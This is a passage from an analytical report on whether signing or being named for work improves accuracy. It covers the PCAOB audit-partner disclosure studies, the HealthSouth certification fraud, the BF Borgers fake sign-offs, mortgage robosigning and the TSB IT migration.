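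The large accounting firms opposed the signature. They said partners already cared about their reputations and faced inspections, and that signing would expose them to more lawsuits and raise costs. They also said it would mislead investors into thinking an audit is one person's work. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wanted the signature.

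After six years of proposals, the PCAOB decided that audit firms would name the partner on a separate form, Form AP, which the board publishes on its website. The partner still signs the firm's name on the audit report. The firm has 35 days to file the form after the report first appears in an SEC filing. The requirement began with audit reports issued on January 31, 2017, and still applies to recent audits under the PCAOB's *Rule 3211. Auditor Reporting of Certain Audit Participants*. Steven Harris, a board member who had favored having partners sign their own names, called the form a compromise.

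Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose in the first year of the rule, and that auditors finished sooner. They also looked up each partner's gender, education, workload and social connections. Some of these traits were associated with fees or delays, but none with audit quality. The researchers concluded that their findings supported the board's case for the rule.

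Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied the same rule in the same months and were much more doubtful. The same Li had found improvement in Britain, so the disagreement is not between opposing groups of researchers.

### How the comparison group changes the answer

The two American studies found similar changes but disagree about whether the rule caused them. Cunningham and colleagues compared each company's audit with its audit a year earlier and found that several measures of quality had improved and fees had risen, roughly as Burke and colleagues had found.

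An invented example shows why this is hard to tell. Suppose that auditors miss ten errors per hundred audits in 2016 and only eight in 2017, after the rule makes their names public. A before-and-after study would credit the rule with preventing two errors. Now suppose that at another group of companies, where the partners' names were already public, auditors missed nine errors in 2016 and seven in 2017. The estimated effect of the rule is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

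(8 − 10) − (7 − 9) = 0

Audits improved just as much where the rule had revealed nothing new, so something else was probably improving audits in both groups. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

Cunningham and colleagues used two main comparison groups. The first was companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and kept a recording or transcript online. The researchers searched the websites of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, and found 167 that had done this for their 2016 meetings. These partners' names were already public, so if naming makes partners more careful, the new form should have affected them less.

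The second group was companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the seven months before the rule took effect. The partners on those audits worked under much the same economic conditions but did not have to be named on a form.

Measured this way, most of the improvement disappeared. The rule had no statistically significant effect on eight of nine measures of audit quality. The exception was how quickly companies recognized bad news in their earnings compared with good news. Fees rose about 4 percent more at companies with newly named partners than at those that had named theirs earlier, but the second comparison showed no clear difference in fees.

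Both comparison groups could hide a real effect. Naming a partner at an annual meeting is a weak form of disclosure, but so is naming one on an online form. Form AP also lets anyone look up all of a partner's public-company audits together, which could have put new pressure on partners whose names were already known. For the second group, the problem is timing. The SEC approved the rule in May 2016, so a partner signing in December knew that next year's report would be linked to her name. If she became more careful early, or if her firm tightened its procedures for everyone, the comparison companies would have improved too.

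The study could also have missed a modest but worthwhile effect. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that any benefit on the eight measures was probably no more than a third of a standard deviation, which excludes only a dramatic improvement.

Still, their evidence is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, which couldn't separate the rule's effect from the effects of anything else that happened in 2017. CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication, reports that the researchers thought long-term changes such as better technology might explain the general rise in quality.

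The British result is harder to dismiss, because Carcello and Li also had comparison groups. Those groups were in other countries, where the recession may have affected companies differently. The British rule was also stronger, since partners had to sign the report itself. Britain does not allow class-action lawsuits, so partners there had less to fear from the courts, and a public signature may have increased the pressure on them more than Form AP did in the United States.

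However, a 2014 study mentioned by Cunningham and colleagues found no substantial change in audit quality under a similar Dutch rule requiring a signature on the audit report.

### Longer studies and other countries

The first American studies covered less than a year under the rule, and naming might take longer to work because a partner needs time to build a public record and investors need time to notice it. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit* (2021) covered up to three years before and after the change. Its abstract reports better audits and higher fees. But when the researchers used British companies as the comparison group, they could not rule out that the rule had no effect. British partners had been signing since 2009, so nothing changed for them in 2017.

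The study also found that restatements became more common in the first year of the American rule. This could mean that audits were getting worse, or that named partners were more willing to make clients admit old mistakes. The researchers favor the second explanation because audit fees also grew as a share of what clients paid their auditors, which they take as a sign that auditors depended less on selling other services.

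The same paper summarizes work by Abbott and colleagues, who found that after the rule, auditors became less likely to issue a going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may not survive the coming year. If naming made partners more cautious, one would expect more of these warnings. The drop might be due to a healthier economy or to partners' reluctance to upset a client when they are named.

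Canadian audits allow a more direct test of whether the form of identification matters. Some audit reports gave the auditor's permit number, others gave the partner's name, and a third group of companies had their partners named on the American Form AP. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* compared these arrangements over ten years, using eight measures of quality. Three of the 32 results were statistically significant, and all three pointed to better audits. If naming had no effect and the tests were independent, three or more results would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold about one time in five. The researchers concluded that identification had no widespread effect.

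A related PCAOB rule, which made auditors disclose how long they had worked for each client, has a somewhat better record. *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) found some evidence of more conservative reporting and higher audit quality once disclosure became mandatory. The improvement was not clearly stronger among auditors with long-standing clients, who had the most to fear from the disclosure. The researchers suggest that auditors in general expected more scrutiny and adjusted to it.

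It is unclear whether anyone scrutinizes the names. Doxey and colleagues, whose study the 2021 paper also describes, found that investors responded only weakly to Form AP filings. A recent paper on China, *The Value of Ex Ante Auditor Disclosure*, calls the research on how markets respond to auditors' names inconsistent. In Taiwan, for instance, the name appears inside the annual report, so researchers cannot easily separate investors' reaction to the auditor from their reaction to the company's results. If few investors look up a partner's record, the partner has less reason to worry about it.

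### When a name changes effort

According to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, Cunningham and colleagues offered two explanations for their result. American partners may already have been accountable enough, or naming them on a form separate from the audit report may have been too remote to make them feel more accountable. If the second explanation is right, naming them on the report should work better. The Canadian study included that arrangement and found no widespread benefit, which favors the first explanation. The PCAOB could already penalize partners personally, and clients' shareholders could already sue them, so adding their names to a database changed little about what would happen if an audit went wrong.

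By this reasoning, putting a name on work should most affect people who previously had little to lose. That describes the subordinates in Vance's study who were on poor terms with their manager and, to some extent, British partners before 2009. The Dutch result fits less well. In a company, junior employees probably have the least to lose, but few companies ask them to sub-certify.

Even when people do more work because their name is on it, they may not direct that work to where the errors are. Cunningham and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Carcello and Santore in which named partners gather more evidence, and report more conservatively, than is best. The partner bears the consequences of a public failure, while the client pays for the extra hours. A 4 percent rise in fees with little measurable gain in quality would fit this model, although the fee increase appeared in only one of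 the two comparisons.

At Larkfield, a nervous partner might have her staff pull sixty invoices instead of forty, spread across all three regional offices, and file the results in case anyone sues. The extra invoices would make her sign-off more diligent only if some of them came from Ohio and a missing shipping slip could lead her to withhold approval. The Ohio clerk could tell her where to look, but in the experiment by Lowe and colleagues, people in the clerk's position were less willing to speak up once their superior had signed.

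## What happens to people who certify falsely

If a signature changes behavior mainly when the signer has something to lose, how well the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates work depends on what happens to officers who sign false ones. The first prosecution came within eight months of the Act and involved HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation clinics and surgery centers at about 1,600 locations.

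### An old fraud meets a new certificate

According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2003), HealthSouth began inflating its earnings shortly after it went public in 1986. Each quarter, senior officers compared the real results with what Wall Street analysts expected. If the results fell short, the SEC alleges, the founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, told the officers to "fix it". The accounting staff called the shortfall the "hole" and the false entries that filled it "dirt".

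Many of the false entries understated an estimate. Insurers pay less than a clinic bills, so HealthSouth subtracted an allowance for the difference from its revenue. The staff made this allowance too small, which raised reported profit and left little paper trail. To balance the books, they invented assets and spread them across many clinics in uneven amounts, each below the size the auditors usually questioned. When the auditors asked about one item, the staff altered an invoice from another clinic. According to the SEC, HealthSouth reported pre-tax earnings of $434 million for 2001 but actually earned $9 million.

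In mid-2002 several senior officers, worried about the sworn statement that the SEC had ordered from the heads of large companies by August 14, talked to Scrushy about it. The SEC says Scrushy agreed to stop insisting that future earnings match analysts' forecasts. Later in August, HealthSouth announced that a change in Medicare billing would cost it about $175 million a year, although its own accountants put the cost at $20 million to $30 million. The SEC alleges that Scrushy wanted the announcement to lower forecasts so that the company would need less fraud to meet them.

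Weston Smith, the chief financial officer, was reluctant to sign. In a 2016 talk described by the University of Colorado Denver Business School, he said he had resigned rather than sign the false accounts, and that Scrushy persuaded him to return by promising to clean up the company. The Department of Justice (2003) adds that William Owens, then HealthSouth's president, met Smith to persuade him to certify. Smith signed, and later that month he moved to a job running inpatient operations. He may have had mixed motives for leaving the finance post. The magazine CFO notes that he had married another senior finance executive at the company, and some people thought he had realized what the new Act could mean for him.

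His successor, Malcolm McVay, also threatened not to sign. According to Fox News' *Another Witness Links Scrushy to HealthSouth Fraud*, McVay testified that in September 2002 he expected a missing signature to "shine a bright light" on the accounts. He said Scrushy assured him that he and Owens would correct the inflated cash balance, and McVay signed in November.

Two finance chiefs in a row threatened not to sign, and both gave in. The certificate gave them something to bargain with, but each signed false accounts in return for a promise about later ones.

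### Who signed what

The court and SEC documents give this sequence:

| Date | What they signed | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| August 14, 2002 | Sworn statement on the 2001 annual report, under the SEC's one-time order | Scrushy and Smith |
| August 14, 2002 | Section 906 certification of the second-quarter report | Scrushy and Smith |
| November 14, 2002 | Third-quarter report and its certificates | McVay and, almost certainly, Owens |

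According to the Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Weston L. Smith*, the quarterly report that Smith and Scrushy certified in August overstated HealthSouth's assets by about $1.5 billion, including more than $300 million of cash that did not exist.

The sources conflict on who signed the third-quarter report in November. An announcement by HealthSouth (2003) shows that Owens was chief executive and McVay chief financial officer until January 2003. The Department of Justice says that McVay signed the report, but another of its releases, *Government Seeks More Than $278 Million in Forfeiture* (2003), says that Scrushy did. Scrushy was chairman at the time, so he may have signed in that role, or the release may be wrong. The certificates had to come from Owens, as chief executive.

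In *William T. Owens and Weston L. Smith* (2003), a civil case, the SEC accused both men of fraud but only Owens of breaking the certification rules. This is probably because Smith signed about two weeks before the rule behind the Section 302 certification took effect at the end of August 2002. His Section 906 certification was a matter for criminal prosecutors.

Prosecutors also charged Owens with filing a false certification. The overstatements they described match those in the August certificate, which Owens did not sign, so he apparently faced the charge for his part in getting Smith to sign it.

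### Smith's sentence and Scrushy's acquittal

Smith called a lawyer on February 27, 2003, and met federal investigators on March 11. The Los Angeles Times' *Exec Calls HealthSouth Hot Line a Joke* says he was the first HealthSouth executive to report the fraud to the government. He testified that the company's hotline would have been useless because the employees who answered it reported to Scrushy.

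Eight days after that meeting, prosecutors charged Smith with conspiracy, securities fraud and false certification. The Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003) describes the certification charge as probably the first in the country under the Act. Smith pleaded guilty, and in September 2005 a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.5 million. JURIST's *HealthSouth whistle-blower sentenced to 27 months in prison, $1.5 million fine* (2005) reports that prosecutors had asked for five years and said he would have deserved more if he had not come forward.

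The whistleblower's sentence was the longest in the case up to then. Accounting Today's *HealthSouth Whistleblower Gets Jail Time* reports that three other former finance chiefs, who appeared before different judges, got little or no jail time, including one who got a week. Owens, who secretly recorded Scrushy for the FBI, later received five years, according to CFO. These sentences would have given little encouragement to an executive who had already signed false accounts and was wondering whether to confess.

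Smith also lost his career and most of what he had made. BioWorld reports that the court in the SEC's civil case ordered him to give up about $6.9 million, including interest. The court counted the $1.5 million from the criminal case toward that sum and waived the rest after he described his finances under oath. It also permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

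Scrushy went on trial in 2005. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors had Owens's recordings. The defense argued that these executives had run the fraud themselves and hidden it from Scrushy. In June the jury acquitted him of all 36 remaining charges, including false certification.

The verdict is weak evidence about the certification charge by itself. Lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* pointed out that the jurors had to complete a 37-page verdict form, and that the certification charge depended on the same question as the fraud charges, which was whether Scrushy knew about the fraud. If the jurors had believed he did, they would have had to conclude that he also certified falsely.

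Scrushy fared worse in civil cases. He settled the SEC's fraud claims for $81 million in 2007, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth executive sentenced to 5 months in prison* (2010). When shareholders sued him, he testified that he had known nothing about the fraud until the FBI raid, as Courthouse News' *Scrushy Testifies at Civil Trial* reports. The judge ruled against him in 2009 and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. A civil judge needs only to find a claim more likely true than not, while a criminal jury must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt.

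Supporters of certification can point out that the certificate troubled two executives who had gone along with the fraud for years, and that one of them eventually exposed it. Critics can answer that executives still signed every required certificate, and that Scrushy won his criminal trial by claiming ignorance, a defense Congress had hoped to take away. HealthSouth shows little about checking, because Smith and McVay already knew the accounts were false when they signed.

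### What the signer knew

Suppose Larkfield's Ohio manager deliberately recorded the $12 million of pumps too early, and the chief executive certified the accounts. What happens to her depends mostly on what she knew and what she did to find out.

| What the chief executive did | What she may face |
|---|---|
| Knew the sales were false | Prosecution under Section 906, and civil or criminal fraud charges |
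| Saw glaring warning signs but signed anyway | Civil fraud claims, and a criminal charge only if prosecutors can prove that she deliberately avoided the truth |
| Saw no warning signs and checked nothing | A civil charge of false certification, or of negligence |
| Checked carefully, but the Ohio manager deceived her | No charge over the certificate, but possibly repayment of her bonus |

Courts have set a high bar for the second row. Zito's *SOX 302 Certifications* reviews a 2006 ruling about the company NDC Health. Investors argued that the officers' certificates helped to prove fraud, but the appeals court held that a certificate counts as evidence of fraud only if the signer had reason to know of the errors, or should have suspected them because of "red flags" such as glaring irregularities. The judges reasoned that any accounting mistake at a public company would otherwise become a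 fraud case.

Investors in the security company WatchGuard argued that Congress had passed the Act to end the "head-in-the-sand" defense. The judge accepted that signing a certificate made it somewhat more reasonable to suspect that an officer who didn't know about the errors had been reckless, but dismissed the case because the investors had too few other facts.

These standards give officers an incentive not to look. An officer who opens the Ohio file, finds something odd and signs anyway is in more danger than one who never opens it and so sees no red flags. A rule against signing without a basis would remove this incentive, and in 2016 a federal appeals court had to decide whether the SEC already had such a rule.

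### SEC v. Jensen

In 2011 the SEC sued Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and chief financial officer of Basin Water, a California company that sold groundwater treatment systems. The SEC alleged that the company had reported revenue from sales that were not genuine. After a trial without a jury, the judge ruled for both men on every claim.

On appeal, the officers argued that Rule 13a-14, the SEC rule that requires the Section 302 certification, obliged them only to sign and file the certificate. On that reading, Larkfield's chief executive could obey the rule by filing a certificate on time, even if she knew it was false.

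The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in August 2016. It held that a duty to certify includes a duty to certify truthfully, and that an officer who signs without a sufficient basis breaks the rule. This comes close to a legal ban on ritual sign-off. However, the court left open whether lacking a basis is enough, or whether the SEC must also prove that the officer knew she lacked one. If it must, an officer who never thought about the matter might still escape liability.

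Section 304 of the Act applies when a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay any bonuses they received, and any profits they made from selling the company's shares, in the 12 months after it first published the faulty accounts. The Ninth Circuit also held that they must repay this money even if the misconduct was not their own.

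The appeals court sent the case back for a jury trial, but the parties settled first. In September 2017 both officers accepted judgments without admitting the SEC's claims. *Final Judgment as to Defendant Peter L. Jensen* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2017) ordered Jensen to pay a $130,000 penalty, barred him from running a public company for three years, and made him repay $1,551,077 under Section 304 to a trust set up for what remained of Basin Water. Tekulve received the same penalty and a one-year bar, but had to repay only $1,200 (*Securities and Exchange Commission v. Peter L Jensen et al*, same court, 2017).

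Jensen's repayment was about twelve times his penalty, so most of what he paid was owed under the provision that requires no personal fault. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether either man had a sufficient basis for signing. The case also left open what state of mind the SEC has to prove.

The SEC used Section 304 again in 2022 at Granite Construction, a California builder. Senior officers returned close to $2 million, though the SEC did not accuse them of misconduct. Stock-exchange rules have gone further since December 2023, requiring listed companies to recover bonuses that executives earned on figures the company later corrects, even if nobody did anything wrong.

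Recovering pay in this way gives a chief executive a reason to look into Ohio, because she loses her bonus if the figures are wrong, even if she didn't know. But she loses it just the same if she checked carefully and was deceived. These rules reward accurate accounts, which a signer can influence but cannot guarantee.

### How many cases there are

At HealthSouth alone, prosecutors charged at least four executives with false certification. Smith, Owens and McVay pleaded guilty, and a jury acquitted Scrushy. A national total is harder to establish because prosecutors usually bring the charge alongside fraud charges, and a plea bargain may keep only one of the two.

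Zito reviewed the SEC's enforcement actions over the Act's first five years and found that it pursued false Section 302 certifications only where there was also fraud or a serious accounting irregularity. Three of his four examples involved executives who had allegedly backdated stock options to make them more valuable. Zito argues that in such cases the SEC added the certification charge to a fraud case it could have brought anyway.

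A later case came closer to resting on the certificates alone. In 2014 the SEC accused the chief executive and former chief financial officer of QSGI, a small Florida computer-equipment company, of hiding problems with inventory controls from the auditors while certifying that they had disclosed them. The SEC also said that the chief executive had signed a report describing an evaluation of the controls in which he took no part. If so, his signature was a formality. But the SEC also alleged that QSGI had kept false inventory records, so the case was not only about false certification.

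### Managers lower in the chain

The Section 302 rules do not cover sub-certifiers, and as of 2007 Zito had found no case in which the SEC treated an inaccurate sub-certification as a violation of those rules.

Zito did find one case that involved sub-certifications. Medicare paid hospitals extra for treating extraordinarily sick patients, and the SEC alleged that executives of the hospital chain Tenet Healthcare exploited a loophole in these payments to meet earnings targets without telling investors. After an analyst suggested where the growth was coming from, the company's shares lost about half their value, or $11.3 billion. The executives whom the SEC charged had all signed sub-certifications, but they had also been responsible for the company's financial reporting, and Zito calls the forms "beside the point".

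In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, over what they had told investors about cybersecurity. Hackers had used the company to reach its customers' networks. The SEC's allegations included that Brown had signed sub-certifications on the company's security controls, which senior executives relied on. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, leaving mainly claims about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

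In both cases the main accusations concerned other conduct, and the forms were supporting evidence. The same is true of Hofmann at Kraft Heinz, who had approved the misleading contracts himself. A manager who signs without reading and has done nothing else wrong therefore has little to fear from the SEC, though her employer could still discipline or fire her.

### Whether chief executives lose their jobs

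For chief executives too, losing the job is a more likely penalty than prison. But *The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) found that the Act made boards at companies subject to all of its rules less willing to replace the chief executive after a restatement.

The researchers compared small companies on either side of a size limit. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares were temporarily exempt from Section 404, which requires reports on internal controls. Those with $75 million to $150 million had to comply but were otherwise similar. The researchers counted a chief executive as replaced if he or she left within a year of the company announcing a restatement.

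| Companies that restated | Replaced before the Act | Replaced after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from Section 404 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Subject to Section 404 | 6 of 27 (22%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |

After adjusting for company size, press coverage and the seriousness of the restatement, Pozner and colleagues estimate that exempt companies became 45 percent more likely to replace their chief executive, while companies under the full rules became 26 percent less likely. They argue that a company under the full rules can point to its compliance as a sign of good management, even though its accounts were wrong. An exempt company can't, so it fires someone to show that it takes the problem seriously. They found no similar change for chief financial officers, who are closer to the accounts but less visible to the public, which suggests that the firings were partly for the sake of appearances.

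The study does not test the effect of the officers' signatures, because chief executives in both groups had to sign the same Section 302 and Section 906 certifications. The groups differed only in whether the company had to report on its controls. The larger companies did not have to do so until late 2004, more than two years into the four-year period that the researchers treat as "after the Act".

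The samples are also very small. If one more of the six exempt companies had replaced its chief executive before the Act, the rate there would have been 33 percent instead of 17. At companies under the full rules, the unadjusted rate barely changed, so the reported decline appears only after the statistical adjustments. The simple difference between the two groups after the Act, 8 of 17 against 8 of 34, is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

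The researchers repeated the analysis with invented size limits of $60 million and $90 million and found no consistent effect, which makes it less likely that company size alone explains the result. But their earlier study, which used a broader set of companies, found that chief executives became more likely to lose their jobs after the Act. They also cite work by Burks, who found that boards shifted from dismissing chief executives to cutting their bonuses as restatements became less severe. Pozner and colleagues therefore conclude only that complying with the Act may have protected some chief executives, not that the Act failed.

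### Do few cases mean that the threat works?

Defenders of certification can reply that if the threat of prosecution deters people from certifying falsely, there will be no false certifications to prosecute. The HealthSouth case offers some evidence that the threat can deter, since Scrushy agreed to stop demanding inflated earnings after his officers brought up the approaching certification deadline.

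The number of cases can't tell us whether the threat of punishment works, because it depends both on how many officers sign falsely and on how many of those the authorities catch and charge. Suppose prosecutors and the SEC together bring ten cases a year. There could be 20 false signers, if they charge half of them, or 1,000, if they charge one in a hundred. The threat would be working well with 20 and poorly with 1,000, but the number of cases would be the same.

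At HealthSouth, the chance of detection was low for a long time. The fraud had lasted about 16 years when Smith signed, and it took an insider to expose it. The certificate may have both helped and hindered that exposure. Before August 14, the threat of prison gave Smith a reason to refuse to sign. Once he had signed, reporting the fraud meant confessing to a new crime, and he waited almost seven months to do it. Companies face a milder version of this problem, since those that admit weak controls early have tended to face higher penalties if a restatement follows.

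## Signatures given without the work behind them

Weston Smith and Malcolm McVay knew that HealthSouth's accounts were false when they signed. Other signers don't know whether the work is right, because they haven't checked it. Outsiders seldom find out unless something else goes wrong, but investigators have reconstructed what signers did and didn't do at an American audit firm, the largest US mortgage companies and a British bank.

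### One employee, three sign-offs

BF Borgers, an audit firm in Colorado, worked for hundreds of companies. In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with a fraud that affected more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023.

An auditor's working papers record what the team tested and what it found. For Larkfield Pumps, they would list the forty invoices the staff pulled and note whether each had a shipping slip. The SEC found that Borgers had his staff copy a client's old papers, change the dates and pass them off as new work. If Larkfield's papers were copied this way, they would show forty matched invoices for a year in which nobody had pulled any. The papers that Borgers's staff copied also described planning meetings that had never taken place, at which a team should discuss the client's business and where its accounts might go wrong.

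An American audit firm cannot issue its report until an engagement quality reviewer, a second auditor from outside the team, approves the audit. She evaluates the team's work in the areas where a serious error is most likely, without repeating its tests, and she must know enough to have led the audit herself. Suppose Larkfield's audit partner has spent weeks with the company's finance staff and has accepted their explanation for a jump in December sales. The reviewer, who hasn't spent those weeks with the staff, can ask to see the shipping slips. If she isn't satisfied, she can withhold her approval.

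BF Borgers skipped this review for at least 1,625 filings, or at least 75 percent of the client filings that used its work, according to the SEC order quoted in King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Its records showed the approvals anyway. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's account of the order, *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*, says the audit firm's software let the staff auditor, the engagement partner and the reviewer each sign off on a document electronically. Borgers gave one employee the usernames for all three roles, and that employee entered the three sign-offs within seconds of each other.

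The software could record which account was used, but not who used it or whether that person had read anything. The sign-off times were better evidence than the names, since three people cannot examine the same paper in turn within a few seconds.

Inspectors from the PCAOB, the audit regulator, had already found that all the firm's quality reviewers recorded their work through one shared account, under the initials "DA" (*2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC*, 2022). Engagement partners could use the account too, so a partner could approve her own audit. Nobody could tell from the record which reviewer, if any, had looked at it.

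Even the reviews that took place were probably thin. The firm grew from 80 public-company clients in 2019 to 168 in 2021. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year and one reviewer for 103. If each worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing else, the partner would have had less than 14 hours per audit and the reviewer about 19. Two people did roughly 96 percent of the reviews, and the inspectors thought neither knew enough for the job. In all ten audits the PCAOB examined, the reviewer had missed a deficiency in an area the audit team itself had marked as a significant risk.

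Borgers could keep this going because very few people saw the working papers. Investors saw only the firm's signature on the audit report. A client might have noticed that nobody was asking for this year's invoices, but it needed an audit report to file its accounts and may not have wanted to complain. The PCAOB did see the papers, but by law it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year, and it publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problem. Investors would have had to wait until about the end of 2023 to read about the shared account. Researchers have struggled to detect effects from the American rule on naming audit partners, and the rule did little here either. The firm was late filing the form that names the partner in five of the ten audits.

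After its own inspection in 2023, Canada's audit regulator barred the firm from taking on new listed clients and required it to appoint an independent monitor and a quality reviewer from outside the firm (CPAB, 2024). An outside reviewer would not depend on Borgers for her job, and Borgers could not approve an audit in her name by giving her username to an employee.

The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Both accepted a permanent ban on practicing as accountants before the SEC. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group, clients had to hire new auditors, and some needed old accounts audited again.

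### Thousands of sworn statements a month

In about half of US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a borrower's home. An employee usually swears in an affidavit, a written statement made under oath, that the lender holds the mortgage, that the borrower has fallen behind, and that she knows this personally from the records. Courts decided most of these cases on the documents, without a trial, so the affidavit took the place of a witness. The judge couldn't see how long the employee had spent on it, just as a judge today can't see how closely a lawyer read a filing drafted with AI.

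In the fall of 2010, reports spread that mortgage companies were "robosigning", or having employees sign affidavits without checking the facts. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) insures many mortgages and pays the lender when a borrower defaults. Its inspector general examined the five largest companies that managed these loans.

The figures for how many documents were signed come mainly from the signers themselves, as recorded in three 2012 reviews by the HUD Office of Inspector General. *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* reports that the leader of the foreclosure team at Ally, formerly GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month. *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* reports that several employees admitted to signing as many as 600 documents a day. *Bank of America Corporation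 Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* combines sworn testimony with the bank's own logs.

Dividing the time by the number of documents shows how little checking was possible:

| Signer | Documents | Time for signing | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally team leader | 10,000 in a month | 21 full working days of eight hours | 1 minute |
| Busiest Wells Fargo signers | 600 in a day | A full eight-hour day | 48 seconds |
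| Wells Fargo signers, on many mornings | More than 100 | The 30 minutes the bank suggested | Under 18 seconds |
| Bank of America manager | 100 in a day | Half an hour or less, by her own estimate | 18 seconds or less |
| Another Bank of America manager | 8,884 in July 2010 | Two hours a day, by her own estimate | 17 seconds |

The first two rows are generous because they assume the signer did nothing else all day. The last row conflicts with the manager's own testimony that she spent two to three minutes on each document. At that pace, two hours a day would have covered only about 1,300 documents in July. Even if, as a notary at the bank said, about half the paperwork was duplicates, the manager had only about half a minute for each separate document.

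Most signers checked only that their name was on the form. Bank of America's quality-control staff testified that they focused on whether the name stamps were straight and legible. One manager said a vice president had told her the information was already verified, so she only had to find the sticky note marking where to sign. Employees in India did verify the amounts owed, but none of the witnesses could explain how.

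The signers also could not reasonably rely on their colleagues, because they did not know who had checked the figures or what the check involved, and they had no way to hear about a problem.

Notarization by a second person should have made the process safer, because the notary has to watch the employee sign and confirm her identity. At Wells Fargo, notaries stamped up to 1,000 documents a day, usually without seeing anyone sign, and some stamped documents that nobody had signed yet. Bank of America's records showed that one employee had notarized her own signature twice. As at BF Borgers, the second signature implied a check that had not taken place.

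### A manager who tried checking

Workloads set by managers explain much of this. In March 2008, Wells Fargo cut the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Signers learned by email that documents would arrive at 9 a.m. and be due back by noon, and that they should set aside 30 minutes for them. Some told their superiors that they could not keep up or were uncomfortable swearing to facts they had not verified.

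One mid-level manager then started a two-week trial on her own initiative. She and her staff would read and verify every affidavit before signing it, to show how many people the job needed. Within days, so many unsigned affidavits had piled up that senior managers noticed. She told the HUD Office of Inspector General that they ordered her to stop the trial and go back to signing without reading.

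The bank had planned its staffing on the assumption that nobody would read the documents. Under that plan, a signer who checked each file would miss her deadline even if every file was in order. Threatening to punish her for false statements would have given her a reason to check the files but no time to do so.

The banks could argue that most of the borrowers were behind on their payments. Ally announced in October 2010 that it had found no evidence of inappropriate foreclosures. At Bank of America, the inspector general's staff recalculated the seven sampled affidavits that stated amounts for a court judgment. The unpaid loan balance matched the insurance claim in all seven, and the errors in interest ranged from $16 to $470. Seven affidavits are too few to estimate an error rate, but they fit the banks' argument that the signed statements were often close to right.

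Even so, the signatures would have looked the same if the borrower had paid or the lender had the wrong house. Bank of America did transfer one California property to the government using the legal description of a property on another street.

The evidence has gaps. Bank of America's logs were incomplete. Ally's employees invoked their right not to incriminate themselves, so the figures for that company rest on one man's testimony in other lawsuits. Wells Fargo insisted that its managers and lawyers sit in on interviews with the nine signers who had reported questionable practices. These obstacles more likely hid bad practice than exaggerated it, although the inspector general gave the banks no chance to comment on the drafts.

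In February 2012 the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the Justice Department and 49 states. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), more than $20 billion of this was relief for borrowers, such as smaller debts and cheaper loans, and about $684 million went to the federal government. The companies also had to train signers to review reliable evidence of the default and of the lender's right to foreclose, and ensure that they did so.

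Making sure that such a review is meaningful is harder. Wells Fargo had started training its signers to verify affidavits in October 2010, but the inspector general was still worried because signers were comparing the affidavit with a summary on a computer screen instead of with the underlying records. If the summary was wrong, the affidavit could match it and still be false.

### TSB's weekend move

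The British case involved a senior executive with ample staff and expert advice. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has made senior UK bankers personally answerable for particular parts of their bank. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to ensure those parts follow the rules. A regulator can therefore penalize an honest manager for asking too few questions. American courts, by contrast, have not settled whether an officer who never thought about her basis for signing has broken the certification rule.

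TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB, TSB decided to move to a new system built by SABIS, Sabadell's technology arm. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's dealings with SABIS. He had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain.

SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, with which TSB had no direct contracts for this work. Before the move, TSB wanted assurance that everyone was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the bank regulator's account of its case against Abarca, gives the sequence:

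- On April 4, 2018, SABIS asked its most important subcontractors to confirm that they were ready.
- On April 5, SABIS wrote to Abarca that three of the four had confirmed. It added that some tests were still to come but that it felt "comfortable" about them.
- On April 10, the fourth confirmation arrived.
- On April 17, SABIS finished the remaining tests, and Abarca signed a statement for the board.
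- On April 18, the board considered a 972-page memo recommending the move.
- The move took place over the weekend of April 20 to 22.

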